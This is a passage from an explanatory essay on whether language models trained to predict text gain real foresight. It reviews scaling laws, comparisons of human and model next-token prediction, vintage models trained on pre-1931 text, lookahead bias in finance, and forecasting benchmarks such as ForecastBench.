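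Networks trained on sequences that showed every intermediate state learned all the training transitions, but got less than 1% of the ones left out of training right, no better than chance. Making the network 17 times larger didn't help. Detkov and Thomson then hid the intermediate states, so the network had to predict where two moves would lead without being given where the first one ended. Accuracy on the left-out transitions rose to at least 93%. Hiding the states also worked for some other rules, such as two actions having the same result in either order. But neither kind of training taught the networks that repeating an action a fixed number of times leads back to the start.

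Even the better networks recovered few facts that required several rounds of inference. In a world where the order of actions didn't matter, a network trained on two-move paths recovered 95% of the facts that followed directly from its training data. It recovered 49% of those that required one more round of inference, 15% of those that required two more and 5% of those that required three. Training on four-move paths raised the share recovered with one more round from 49% to about 95%.

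Detkov and Thomson found that wording had a similar effect in real language models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters. They trained the models further on facts about families, written either as "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera" or as "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". When asked for grandparents, models trained on the first wording were right about 1% of the time, compared with 73% for those trained on the second. The second wording comes close to stating the answer, which probably accounts for part of the gain. In an artificial world with the same rule, accuracy fell from 92% to 50% when the researchers removed paths that gave such hints. Neither wording taught the models to infer that Dana is Ines's child, a failure related to the "reversal curse".

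In these tests, the model had to answer immediately, without the relevant facts in its prompt. A model that reasons in writing could first recall that Dana's parent is Ines, then that Ines's parent is Vera, and combine the two. Forecasts often need longer chains of reasoning, as when a drought raises the price of wheat, which leads to protests, which force a minister to resign. A model that has read about each link separately may not connect them in a single prediction, but might if it can write out the steps.

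## How prediction loss relates to capability

Researchers can check directly what a network has learned in a small world, but with web text they often have to rely on the loss alone. The loss falls predictably as developers train larger models on more text, and many people take this as evidence that the models' abilities will rise just as predictably.

### The scaling law

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the losses of models they have already trained, so that they can predict the loss of a larger one. The most widely used form, which Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, say Hoffmann and colleagues popularised in 2022, is

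$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

Here *N* is the model's number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. The term *A*/*N*^*a* is the extra loss from the model being too small, and *B*/*D*^*b* is the extra loss from training on too little text. Researchers choose the five constants to fit their data. If *a* is 0.3, for example, halving the size term takes about ten times as many parameters.

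The computing power needed for training, *C*, is roughly proportional to *N* times *D*. When developers divide it between size and data in the best way, the formula becomes

$$L - E \;\propto\; C^{-ab/(a+b)}$$

If *a* and *b* are both 0.3, the exponent is 0.15, and halving the gap between *L* and *E* takes about 100 times as much compute.

*E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, a post about Epoch AI's forecasting work, equates *E* with the entropy of natural text "under certain assumptions". Researchers estimate *E* by extrapolating from finite models, and the estimate applies only to the dataset and tokens they used. Legal contracts, for example, have lower entropy than jokes.

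The fitted *E* can also be too high. A scaling law fitted to networks stuck on the path-star shortcut would give an *E* of 0.40 nats, although the entropy floor for that task is zero. If every network trained on web text failed to use the same clues about future events, *E* would include the resulting loss, and the events would look unpredictable.

The law also holds only for well-tuned models. Lourie and colleagues fitted it to networks of 4 to 34 million parameters, trying different training settings, such as the learning rate, at each size. They couldn't see a law when they tried four combinations of settings per size, but when they tried 256, the curve accurately predicted the losses of networks with up to 268 million parameters.

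### Gwern's argument about the last bits

The formula predicts a model's loss, but not what the model can do. Scaling arguments add the premise that a lower loss requires more ability. If so, since more compute predictably lowers the loss, it will also predictably bring more ability. The best-known version of this argument is *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay that the independent writer Gwern published in 2020, after OpenAI announced GPT-3.

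Gwern measures loss in bits per character. A model that guesses at random has a loss of 8 bits, and learning how common each letter is brings this down to about 5. Learning to spell brings it to 3 or 4, and learning which words go together brings it below 3. At about 2 bits, the model's sentences start to make sense. From then on, each improvement is smaller and harder to get.

One of his examples is "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that gives "he" and "she" equal probability incurs one bit of loss on the pronoun. That is only 0.014 bits per character over the sentence's 73 characters, yet any reader would notice the wrong pronoun. Failing to account for a character's death, or predicting that ice cream will melt in a freezer, also adds very little to the average loss.

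Gwern put human performance at about 0.7 bits per character and thought models were still more than 0.4 bits behind. To close the gap, a model would have to stop making all the mistakes that cause it, so he concluded that "the last bits are deepest". He compared this to how people make millions of ordinary decisions equally well, but a single bad one can put someone in prison.

Gwern is right that a tiny change in the average loss can reflect an important ability, such as forecasting a vote. But we can't tell from the average whether a model has gained such an ability or just memorised more place names. Gwern shows that understanding lowers the loss, but not that a lower loss requires understanding, except perhaps very close to perfect prediction.

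Gwern raised a similar doubt. He called the argument "logically impeccable" but had never found it convincing, partly because a model might keep absorbing facts without learning to reason. He was persuaded because GPT-3 could do things GPT-2 couldn't. He also said that, as far as he knew, nobody could predict which abilities the next drop in loss would bring. *larger language models may disappoint you*, a reply on LessWrong, points out that the case for further scaling relies entirely on comparing GPT-2 with GPT-3. Knowing what a perfect predictor could do doesn't tell us how accurate a model must be to do the same.

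### People against small models

Gwern assumed that people were still better than models at predicting text. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) tested this with 60 people. Each person went through a passage from the web, guessing each token before seeing it.

The players made 18,530 guesses and averaged 29% correct, while GPT-3 got 56% on the same dataset. Even GPT-Neo-125M, which is about 1,400 times smaller, beat every player. Practice didn't seem to help much. The seven players who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

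The game counted only a player's top guess, whereas the loss depends on the probability given to the token that came next. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so Shlegeris and colleagues ran a second game with 54 people. It showed them two tokens, one from the real text and one from a small GPT-2 model, and asked how likely each was to be the right one. If *h*(*x*) is the probability a person would give to token *x*, and *y* is the true token, then

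$$h(y) = \left(\sum_x \frac{h(x)}{h(y)}\right)^{-1}$$

For example, suppose there are four possible words and a player thinks each of the three wrong ones is half as likely as the right one. Counting the right word as 1, the ratios add up to 2.5 (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5), so the player gives the right word a probability of 1/2.5, or 40%. With the full vocabulary, the researchers used about ten samples per prompt and weighted them to represent the rest.

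By this measure too, people did worse than small models such as GPT-2-large. The estimate is rough because it treats all players as having the same probabilities and assumes they answered to maximise their expected score, which Shlegeris and colleagues call questionable. But using so few samples tends to make a predictor look better than it is, so this error probably favoured the humans.

An earlier claim that people had a perplexity of 12, compared with 20.5 for GPT-3, had suggested that people predict text better than GPT-3. Shlegeris and colleagues traced the human figure to a study in which people rated how human sentences sounded. The study had tested only weak models and extrapolated far beyond them. The two figures also came from different collections of text.

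Critics objected that the guessing game was unfair to people. Players had to read a screen and get used to an odd way of splitting up words, while the models received the text directly and had trained on this exact task. The brain may also predict words better than a person can consciously report. The objection has some merit, because the gap shrank considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words. However, this also removed many of the rare names that models may know better.

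Reading experiments avoid part of the problem because participants don't have to guess. People slow down at words they don't expect, so their reading times show roughly how predictable each word was to them. Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, report that better language models used to match these reading times more closely. In studies from around 2022 onwards, better models matched them less closely, because the newer models could easily predict words that still surprised readers.

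Oh and Linzen think this is mainly because the models remember more. Many readers can't complete "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", but a model that has learned the fact predicts "Tupelo". Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion words, while a typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million by age 12. Models also remember the text in front of them almost perfectly. When a passage repeats, they predict each word with near certainty, which human readers don't do. Some of the evidence for this explanation is only correlational, but it would explain how a network can beat people at predicting text without being wiser than they are.

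The objection about fairness matters more for how well brains predict than for foresight. GPT-Neo-125M predicted the next token better than any human player, but nobody would trust it to forecast an election, so superhuman next-token prediction doesn't imply superhuman foresight. A proponent of the scaling argument can fairly reply that it was always about much better predictors, but then human-level understanding can't begin at the point where a model matches people at next-token prediction.

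### How long it takes to spot a model

*Direct Approach*, a report from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, instead considers how low a model's loss must be before a judge can't tell its writing from a person's. It assumes that if nobody can tell a model's work on a task from human work, the model is at least as good at the task as the people who did that work. According to the explainer *Now this is forecasting*, Epoch applied this reasoning to scientific work because it considered automating science the most likely way for software alone to transform the world.

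Imagine an ideal judge who knows the true probabilities *p* of human text and the model's probabilities *q*. The judge starts with even odds on who wrote a text and updates them after each token, according to how likely each writer was to choose it. On average, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the true writer grows by about the excess loss per token. The number of tokens needed to reach odds of *R* to 1 is therefore about

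$$k = \frac{\ln R}{\text{excess loss}}$$

With an excess loss of 0.01 nats per token, the judge needs ln 100 / 0.01, or about 460 tokens (roughly 350 words), to reach odds of 100 to 1 that a text is the model's. With an excess loss of 0.001, that rises to about 4,600 tokens. (Strictly, the excess loss gives the rate for texts written by people. For texts written by the model, the rate is the same divergence with *p* and *q* swapped, which is nearly equal when *p* and *q* are close.) A real judge is less perceptive and would need more text.

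Epoch then uses the scaling law to work out how much compute would reduce the excess loss to a chosen level. If *a* and *b* are both 0.3, reducing it from 0.1 nats to 0.01 takes about 4.6 million times as much compute. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* says the result is best read as an upper bound on how hard it is to train a model that can think reliably over long texts. It is an upper bound because a model can be much better than people at a task and still be easy to tell apart from them, as chess engines are.

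A model can also write text that passes as human without having foresight. A perfect imitation of a columnist would include the columnist's mistakes, and a model can write a plausible result without knowing the real one. Suppose the methods section of a scientific paper gives no hint whether the experiment worked, and half of such experiments do. A model could invent a success half the time and a failure half the time, and its results sections would look human. But it would be wrong about half of the experiments, while the scientists who wrote the real papers knew what had happened.

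### Which abilities follow the loss

Comparing models' losses with their scores on downstream tasks, such as answering questions or solving maths problems, tests the scaling argument more directly. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores jumped suddenly, rose and then fell, were very noisy, showed no trend or got worse as loss fell. The last pattern, called inverse scaling, also occurs in forecasting.

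The text used to measure the loss also mattered. On a conversational question-answering test, models trained on a web collection called RedPajama seemed to improve sooner than models trained on another called C4 when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on computer code, the order reversed.

The 39% isn't a general estimate of how often abilities follow the loss, because results for the same test can differ between sets of models. Lourie, Hu and Cho also looked at 200 checkpoints (saved copies of models) from another project, with 20 million to 1 billion parameters. Scores on one common-sense test had followed an irregular pattern in the first project but improved smoothly in the second. Scores on a reading test seemed to have no trend in the second project but showed one in the first, where the models covered a wider range of losses. They limit their conclusion to current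 practice and think better methods might make more tasks predictable.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports a more optimistic result by predicting task scores directly from training compute instead of from the loss. When the amount of text per parameter is fixed, the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law on several popular tests. So ability can rise predictably with compute on some tasks, even if the average loss predicts it poorly.

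Prediction loss is an imperfect guide to capability partly because averaging over tokens leaves out useful information. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a network to predict models' future test scores from their earlier scores and the probabilities they gave to individual tokens. It did better than similar networks that got only the average loss.

Measuring loss on text relevant to the task can also help predict capability. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, studied the Pythia family of models, which have 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on 128 school maths problems and 128 competition problems. They compared a scaling law based on compute with one based on the probability a model gives to a correct written solution. The constants in the compute law stabilized only when the fit included models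 within about a factor of 100 of the largest model's compute, while the solution-probability law needed only models with up to about 100,000 times less compute. But the two laws were about equally accurate at predicting the largest model's score. For forecasting, the closest equivalent would be the probability a model gives to the tokens that reveal an outcome, before it has seen the outcome.

Loss is a much better guide to ability when models have the same training data. Lourie and colleagues' 2026 paper cites work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues showing that models trained on the same data that reach the same loss have about the same abilities, even when they differ in size, architecture or tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens).

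This finding doesn't contradict the irregular results on the 46 tasks. If two models with the same loss have the same ability, then ability depends on loss, but as loss decreases, ability could still stay flat for a long time and then jump, or it could even fall. The finding does rule out comparing models with different training data by their loss alone. A model trained mostly on code and one trained mostly on news could have the same loss but differ greatly in forecasting ability. This is a problem for the proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist that AI companies adopt cross-entropy as a common measure, since the companies don't train on the same data.

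### What post-training adds

Post-training can also change how ability relates to pretraining. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) collects scores on six benchmarks for about 7,000 model checkpoints from 2022 to 2026, most of them open-weight. For each level of pretraining compute, it estimates the score that only the top 2% of post-trained models exceed.

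With 10^24 arithmetic operations of pretraining, this score was 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on hard competition maths and 42% on difficult science questions. On four of the six benchmarks, a curve fitted to older models also described newer ones well. In maths, newer models kept scoring higher with the same amount of pretraining compute.

On Zhang and colleagues' benchmarks, base models came close to the best post-trained scores on tests that mainly require knowledge, but fell far below them on maths and following instructions. Some base models scored lower than others trained with less compute, while the best post-trained scores rose more steadily with compute. The benchmarks didn't include forecasting, which takes both knowledge and reasoning. If forecasting resembles the knowledge tests, most of a deployed model's forecasting skill comes from pretraining. If it resembles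 maths, a base model's loss could be a poor predictor of how well its post-trained version forecasts, and much of the skill would come from something other than next-token prediction.

### Predicting how people's lives go

Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, tested models on a task much closer to forecasting. The models had to predict one of a person's 2019 answers to the Americans' Changing Lives survey from that person's earlier answers. The survey questioned the same people in six rounds between 1986 and 2019. The task resembles the Fragile Families Challenge, but with multiple-choice questions about adults.

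The researchers first tested 85 small models with the same architecture, trained on the same web text using between 10^18 and 10^20 operations of compute. The loss on the survey answers fell steadily as compute increased, and compute explained 88% of the variation in that loss. So models learn something about how people's lives change by training on web text. This is better evidence than a fall in the average loss on ordinary text, because the researchers measured the loss on the answers themselves.

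But accuracy improved slowly. Ziems and colleagues compared loss with accuracy in 35 open base models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. The best model on this task, Yi 1.5 34B, chose the right answer 65% of the time, with a loss of about 0.9. They estimate that another 5 percentage points would require the loss to fall by 0.36, which would take over 1,000 times as much compute. They also estimate that accuracy would level off at about 77%.

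The 77% appears to come from extending the straight line between loss and accuracy to a loss of zero, not from an observed plateau. Accuracy rises 5 points for every 0.36 drop in loss, so removing the remaining 0.9 would add about 12.5 points to the 65%. But a model with zero loss would give every correct answer a probability of 100%, so its accuracy would also be 100%. The relationship therefore can't stay linear down to zero loss, and extending the line can't establish where the ceiling is. The true ceiling could also be below 77%, because people's lives are partly unpredictable and the loss may never get close to zero.

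The estimate of 1,000 times more compute extrapolates far beyond the compute range of the 85 small models, though it doesn't depend on what happens at zero loss. Ziems and colleagues say their extrapolations show only rough magnitudes. The survey is arguably a better test of foresight than most benchmarks, because individuals' answers are unlikely to appear in web text. Still, the models trained on text written after 2019, so they could have learned in general how Americans' lives had changed by then.

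Simulations of opinions and behaviour mostly improved faster, but scale alone seemed unlikely to improve them on at least a third of the psychology experiments. Ziems and colleagues fine-tuned models of up to 8 billion parameters on five of the experiments most resistant to improvement, and on four of them the larger models weren't reliably better than the smaller ones.

A combined benchmark score, used as a measure of general ability, explained 60% of the variation between models on the life survey. Survey performance was almost uncorrelated with scores for multi-step reasoning and programming, and somewhat more correlated with scores for general knowledge and avoiding common falsehoods. The study tested only base models, 35 in all, so it can't show whether a model that reasons at length or looks things up would do better.

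## Models trained only on old text and tested on what came later

The models that predicted people's 2019 survey answers had also trained on text written after 2019. A vintage language model avoids this problem because its developers train it only on text from before a chosen date. If that date is 1930, researchers can check the model's predictions against decades of later events that it has never read about.

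Training a model only on old text and testing it on what came later is the most direct test of whether text prediction brings foresight. Before post-training, a vintage model has only learned to predict text, so its forecasts can't come from reinforcement learning or a search tool. If it forecast the 1930s better than the best observers of 1930, that would be strong evidence for the claim. Poor forecasts would be weaker evidence against it, because vintage models are still small and that might be why they did badly.

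### Talkie and its rivals

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes the best-known vintage model. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law.

To get a first idea of how well it anticipates the future, Levine and colleagues took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". They measured talkie's loss on each description in bits per byte:

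$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{total loss in nats}}{\ln 2 \times \text{length in bytes}}$$

Talkie's average loss rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This pattern might come from a model that could slightly foresee the 1930s but not the 1960s, or from a model with no foresight.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, ran a similar test with 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of 1700 to 2025. They trained their own model, TypewriterLM, on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913 and compared it with talkie, three smaller vintage models and Llama 3.1, a modern model.

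| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Bits per byte before cutoff | Bits per byte after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 1.138 | 1.605 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 1.235 | 1.604 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 1.455 | 2.038 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.34 billion | 1.671 | 2.254 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 1.650 | 1.960 |
| Llama 3.1 | 2023 | 8 billion | 0.855 | 1.214 |

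The two largest vintage models have the lowest losses on later events, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the models were trained on different text and tested on different sets of later events. Levine and colleagues planned to measure how forecasting improves with size, and hoped to release a model at the level of GPT-3 in the summer of 2026. *Time Machine Experiments* (September 2026) still lists the 13-billion-parameter talkie as one of the largest models of its kind.

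Llama's loss rose by 42% after its cutoff, about the same proportion as talkie's. The figure is rough because only 38 events fell after Llama's cutoff. English hardly changed in those two years, so much of the rise probably comes from losing hindsight. A model can use names and details it has memorized to predict text about past events, but it has read nothing about events after its cutoff. The size of the rise therefore depends on how much the model had memorized about earlier events, as well as on how poorly it predicted later ones.

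Vintage models recall little about events before their cutoffs. Luo and colleagues tested them on the 1,744 events that a modern model could identify. The conversational version of talkie gave the right year and some correct further detail for 34.5% of the events before its cutoff, and the best version of TypewriterLM did so for 6.2%. Talkie scored 49.8% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, about the same as the largest GPT-2 model from 2019, which is roughly a ninth of talkie's size.

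Part of the trouble is that the software used to transcribe the old pages made mistakes. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on conventional machine transcriptions achieved 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same compute. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Modern transcription software makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts, which would invalidate the test.

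Levine and colleagues also built a "modern twin", with the same architecture and training compute as talkie but trained on web text. The twin did better on average, but removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models were similar on core language understanding and numeracy. The fixed supply of pre-1931 text limits how far vintage models can catch up. Levine and colleagues think they could collect well over a trillion tokens of it, enough for a model similar to the original ChatGPT.

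### New words and unforeseen events

Bits per byte on later text depends on both unfamiliar vocabulary and unforeseen events. Even if a model trained only on text from before NASA existed had predicted an American moon landing in the 1960s, it would still have a high loss on the word "NASA" in a description of the landing.

Vocabulary can have a large effect on loss. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained small models on Polish text from 1800 to 1918 and compared their losses on old and new words in matching contexts. The largest model's loss was about 3.1 bits per byte higher on words from after 1918 than on words from the period. Modern Polish models showed no such gap.

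A model's score also depends on the style of the test text. Luo and colleagues rewrote HellaSwag questions about timeless activities, such as cooking and fishing, in the prose of the 1800s. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while the score of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. A vintage model could therefore have a higher loss on a modern summary of a 1935 event just because of the summary's wording.

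These effects would make any forecasting skill hard to detect. In Luo and colleagues' test, talkie's loss rose by 0.467 bits per byte after the cutoff, or about 47 bits over a 100-character description of an event. A much better forecaster that gave the event a probability of 50% instead of 5% would lower the loss by only log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

A better test would compare a model's loss on two descriptions that differ only in the outcome, such as a sentence saying that Roosevelt won the 1932 election and the same sentence with Hoover's name. If the loss were three bits lower for the Roosevelt version, the model would be assigning it eight times the probability, which implies an 89% chance of a Roosevelt win if only he or Hoover could win. Researchers could then score hundreds of such probabilities against what happened.

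Even this comparison needs a correction, because one name may simply be more common in the training text. Duderstadt and Helm (2026), in *A Model of the Language Process*, deal with a similar problem. Their model learns both the words of a document and its year, using American English from 1990 to 2019. When they asked it directly to fill in "President ___ made a speech today", it always favoured Obama, whatever the year. They used Bayes' rule to separate how common a word is from how strongly it points to a particular year:

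$$P(\text{word}\mid\text{context},\text{year}) = \frac{P(\text{year}\mid\text{word},\text{context})}{P(\text{year}\mid\text{context})}\,P(\text{word}\mid\text{context})$$

When the four most likely words were given equal starting probabilities in place of the last term, the answers matched each president's time in office. The training data covered all those years, so this tested the model's ability to date past events rather than forecast new ones, but the same correction could help with forecasts.

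Researchers can also hold the wording constant by comparing models with different training cutoffs. Luo and colleagues describe a family of such models, Ranke-4B, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. If researchers scored the same description of a 1938 event with an early-cutoff model and a late-cutoff one, the difference in scores would come mostly from what each model had read.

### Later knowledge in old text

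The Roosevelt question wouldn't test talkie's foresight, because the model learned the answer in training. Asked who was president in 1936, it names Roosevelt and lists his New Deal laws. It also gives some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues filtered the training text for anachronisms, but documents with wrong dates and old books with later introductions can still get through.

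Talkie's leaked knowledge makes their curve even harder to interpret, because it is mostly about the 1930s and 1940s, the decades when foresight from 1930 would be most likely to show up. A low loss on events from those decades could come from leakage or from foresight.

Luo and colleagues traced some of TypewriterLM's leaks to library records that date a series by its first volume. *Mineral Resources of the United States* began in 1882, so a later volume describing the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 passed the filter. An earlier version of the model had learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from the journal of the House of Representatives, which started in 1789. Even by a lenient standard, no vintage model recalled more than 0.9% of events after its cutoff. This is only partly reassuring, since most of them recalled few events from before the cutoff either.

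Leakage is far worse in ordinary models. In *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, Sarkar and Vafa (2024) gave a language model earnings-call transcripts from late 2019 and asked it to predict the companies' risks for 2020. The term "COVID-19", which didn't exist yet, appeared in 6.8% of the answers. They also had a model predict the winners of very close US House elections from the candidates' biographies. It was right 70–80% of the time, even though researchers commonly treat such elections as unpredictable.

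By their definition, a model's prediction *μ̂* has lookahead bias if it is correlated with *ε*, the irreducible error:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\mu,\varepsilon) \neq 0$$

A forecast made without knowledge of the outcome can't be correlated with *ε*, so if a model's predictions are correlated with it, the model must have had access to the outcome. Close elections are a good test because almost all of the outcome is *ε*.

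Telling a model to ignore later information didn't solve the problem of that information leaking into its predictions. Nor did removing company names, because the model could still identify 70% of the companies from the remaining text. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) found that models performed poorly even at ordering events and spotting anachronisms, which makes it doubtful that they could reliably separate earlier from later information on request. Longer reasoning improved their results substantially.

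Sarkar and Vafa also warn that hindsight can enter through the choice of documents. If a collection of old financial news covers only companies that survived, a model may learn which kinds of company survive even though none of the articles describes later events. Vintage collections could be mildly biased in the same way, since libraries are more likely to keep and scan books that later generations considered important.

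Finance researchers now train models with recent cutoffs, for which they can use clean digital text in nearly modern English. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) presents models with cutoffs as early as 1999. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes models with up to 4 billion parameters, trained on as many as a trillion tokens. On common sense and language comprehension, these models came close to Gemma-3-4B and LLaMA-7B, which were trained without a date limit.

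These models provide some of the best evidence that a text predictor can forecast events after its training cutoff. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes twelve models of 1.3 billion parameters each, with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. After instruction tuning on text from before their cutoffs, the models predicted stock returns from 61,000 sets of company headlines. A trading strategy based on these predictions had a Sharpe ratio (average excess return divided by volatility) of 3.20, which is very high. Models that had trained on text from the outcome period had a further advantage of 0.264 percentage points per standard deviation.

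But a high Sharpe ratio doesn't require great foresight, because a tiny advantage on each trade can produce one over thousands of trades. Judging whether a headline is good news for a company is also much easier than predicting the headline.

### Asking an old model about the future

People have also asked talkie to predict the future. One answer, reported in The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, was that a second world war was unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", though China and Japan might come into conflict. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* reports that another user got a prediction of a world war in 1936. A user also got the prediction that the sun would stop shining by 1999.

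A single answer is one sample from the model's distribution, so neither forecast of war is much evidence of the probability talkie assigns to war. Both answers also resemble what a writer of the time might have said, which is what a good text predictor should produce.

Duvenaud told Futurism that Talkie isn't smart enough to work out its own cutoff date, so it may not distinguish future years from past ones. Asked about 2026, it predicted that steamships would link London and New York in ten days, though the fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five. The forecast sounds more like one from 1860, and much of a vintage model's training text may come from decades before its cutoff. TypewriterLM's text, for example, is concentrated in the nineteenth century.

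Talkie's token probabilities are a better test of foresight than its conversation. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent the English-speaking world of 1831 to 1930. Talkie's base model did best among the open models when they were scored on the probabilities they gave to genuine and false answers. It picked the right missing sentence or phrase 39.5% of the time, compared with 18.2% for its modern twin. But when models had to write their own answers, those trained only on historical text were not competitive with commercial models.

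The conversational version is also less faithful to 1930, because Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge its answers during post-training. They acknowledge that this shaped its behaviour anachronistically.

### Predicting how writing will change

Kocur cites a 2021 study by Lazaridou and colleagues, which predates the current vintage models. It showed that language models do worse on text from after their training period, and that making them larger wasn't enough to fix this. A 2022 study by Luu and colleagues found that further training on newer text recovered only part of the lost performance across eight tasks. These results don't rule out foresight, because the models of 2021 were much weaker than today's and new names would raise even an excellent forecaster's prediction error. But they show that a model can keep improving on text from its own period without closing the gap on later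 text.

Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Future Language Modeling from Temporal Document History*, tried to close part of the gap by training a model to predict how writing would change. They used abstracts of language-technology papers from 2003 to 2019 for training, those from 2020 for tuning and those from 2021 for the test. A second network looked at how each word's use had changed in previous years and computed a bias *B* for the coming year, which they added to GPT-2's usual score *s*:

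$$q(w) \propto e^{\,s(w)+B(w)}$$

For example, if papers had been using "pretrain" more each year, the bias *B* could raise that word's probability. In the best version, the bias also depended on the words already in the abstract, so that the model didn't insert fashionable terms where they made no sense.

Ordinary GPT-2 trained on all the earlier abstracts had a perplexity of 22.76 on the 2021 abstracts. Training on only the three most recent years reduced this to 21.06. The best trend model reached 19.81, an improvement of 0.061 nats per token over the three-year model. A simpler model that used only word counts achieved about two-thirds of that improvement.

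This is limited foresight. The model predicted which topics would become more popular, as an attentive researcher might have done. Li and Flanigan say that random events, new names and lucky discoveries will remain unpredictable. A small addition designed to follow trends improved on ordinary training, which suggests that ordinary training misses some predictable change.

### Predicting research results

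Researchers can also use old cutoffs to test whether a model can make a discovery before reading about it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) proposes giving the model only earlier observations and the requirement that its theory be consistent, and mentions a recent attempt called Machina Mirabilis. Even one later textbook in the training data could invalidate such a test.

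Talkie is far below this level. Levine and colleagues showed vintage models a few Python programs and asked them to write new ones. The correct solutions were all one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one of the best solutions, the model turned an encoding program into a decoding program by changing a plus to a minus, which suggests it had some grasp of inverses. Performance improved slowly with scale.

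BrainBench tests whether a model can recognize the real result of a neuroscience study, which is less demanding than making a discovery. Xiaoliang Luo, Bradley Love and colleagues introduced it in 2024 in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. They took abstracts of recent neuroscience papers and made a second version of each with a different result. Experts had to pick the real one, and a model's pick was the version with the lower perplexity. The models were right about 81% of the time on average and the experts about 63%. Base models did better than their chat versions, so the skill seems to come from pretraining.

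Whether this is foresight depends on how the models do it. People who already knew the result wrote the original abstract, and they may have chosen the background and methods they mentioned to lead up to it. A model could detect that fit without being able to predict the result of an experiment that nobody has run. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences with the results, so they were using the rest of the abstract, but they could have been using it either to predict the result or to detect the fit.

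In later work, the same group found that a GPT-2 model with only 124 million parameters, trained from scratch on neuroscience papers, matched the experts. Models trained on text with its letters in reverse order also did well. These results make it unlikely that the task needs deep reasoning about the brain. Learning which results usually go with which methods may be enough. This kind of pattern completion can still give real foresight, because new experiments often turn out like similar earlier ones, and the experts evidently weren't making full use of those patterns.

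*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen and colleagues, 2025) removes some of the cues by having models predict which of two research ideas will perform better on a set of benchmarks. The test ideas came from papers published after the base model's cutoff. A version of GPT-4.1 that had been trained on thousands of earlier comparisons and could look up papers was right 77% of the time. On a subset about language technology, it scored 64.4%, compared with 48.9% for human experts. But leading models without the special training did no better than guessing, even when they could look up the same papers. On this task, whatever the models had learned about research in pretraining helped them forecast only after further training.

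According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), testing a model on papers published after its training cutoff gives stronger evidence than asking it to rediscover something known, but knowledge of the answer can still leak in indirectly. The strongest evidence would come from questions that are still open, with the prediction and the model's setup recorded before anyone knows the result.

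## Forecasting contests between AI systems and people

In a forecasting contest, people and AI systems submit answers to questions about events that haven't happened yet. This prevents most of the leakage of answers that spoils tests on past events. It also allows a direct comparison with superforecasters, people with a record of ranking among the most accurate forecasters in tournaments. Contests are therefore the best available test of whether any AI system has superhuman foresight.

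### How ForecastBench scores people and machines

Most contests use the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, that regularly generates new questions and compares AI systems with people. Each round is split evenly between dataset questions and market questions, and the two halves count equally. A program writes the dataset questions from templates and regularly updated figures such as share prices and economic statistics. The market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. One example, given in the institute's *How well can large language models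 predict the future?* (2025), is whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.

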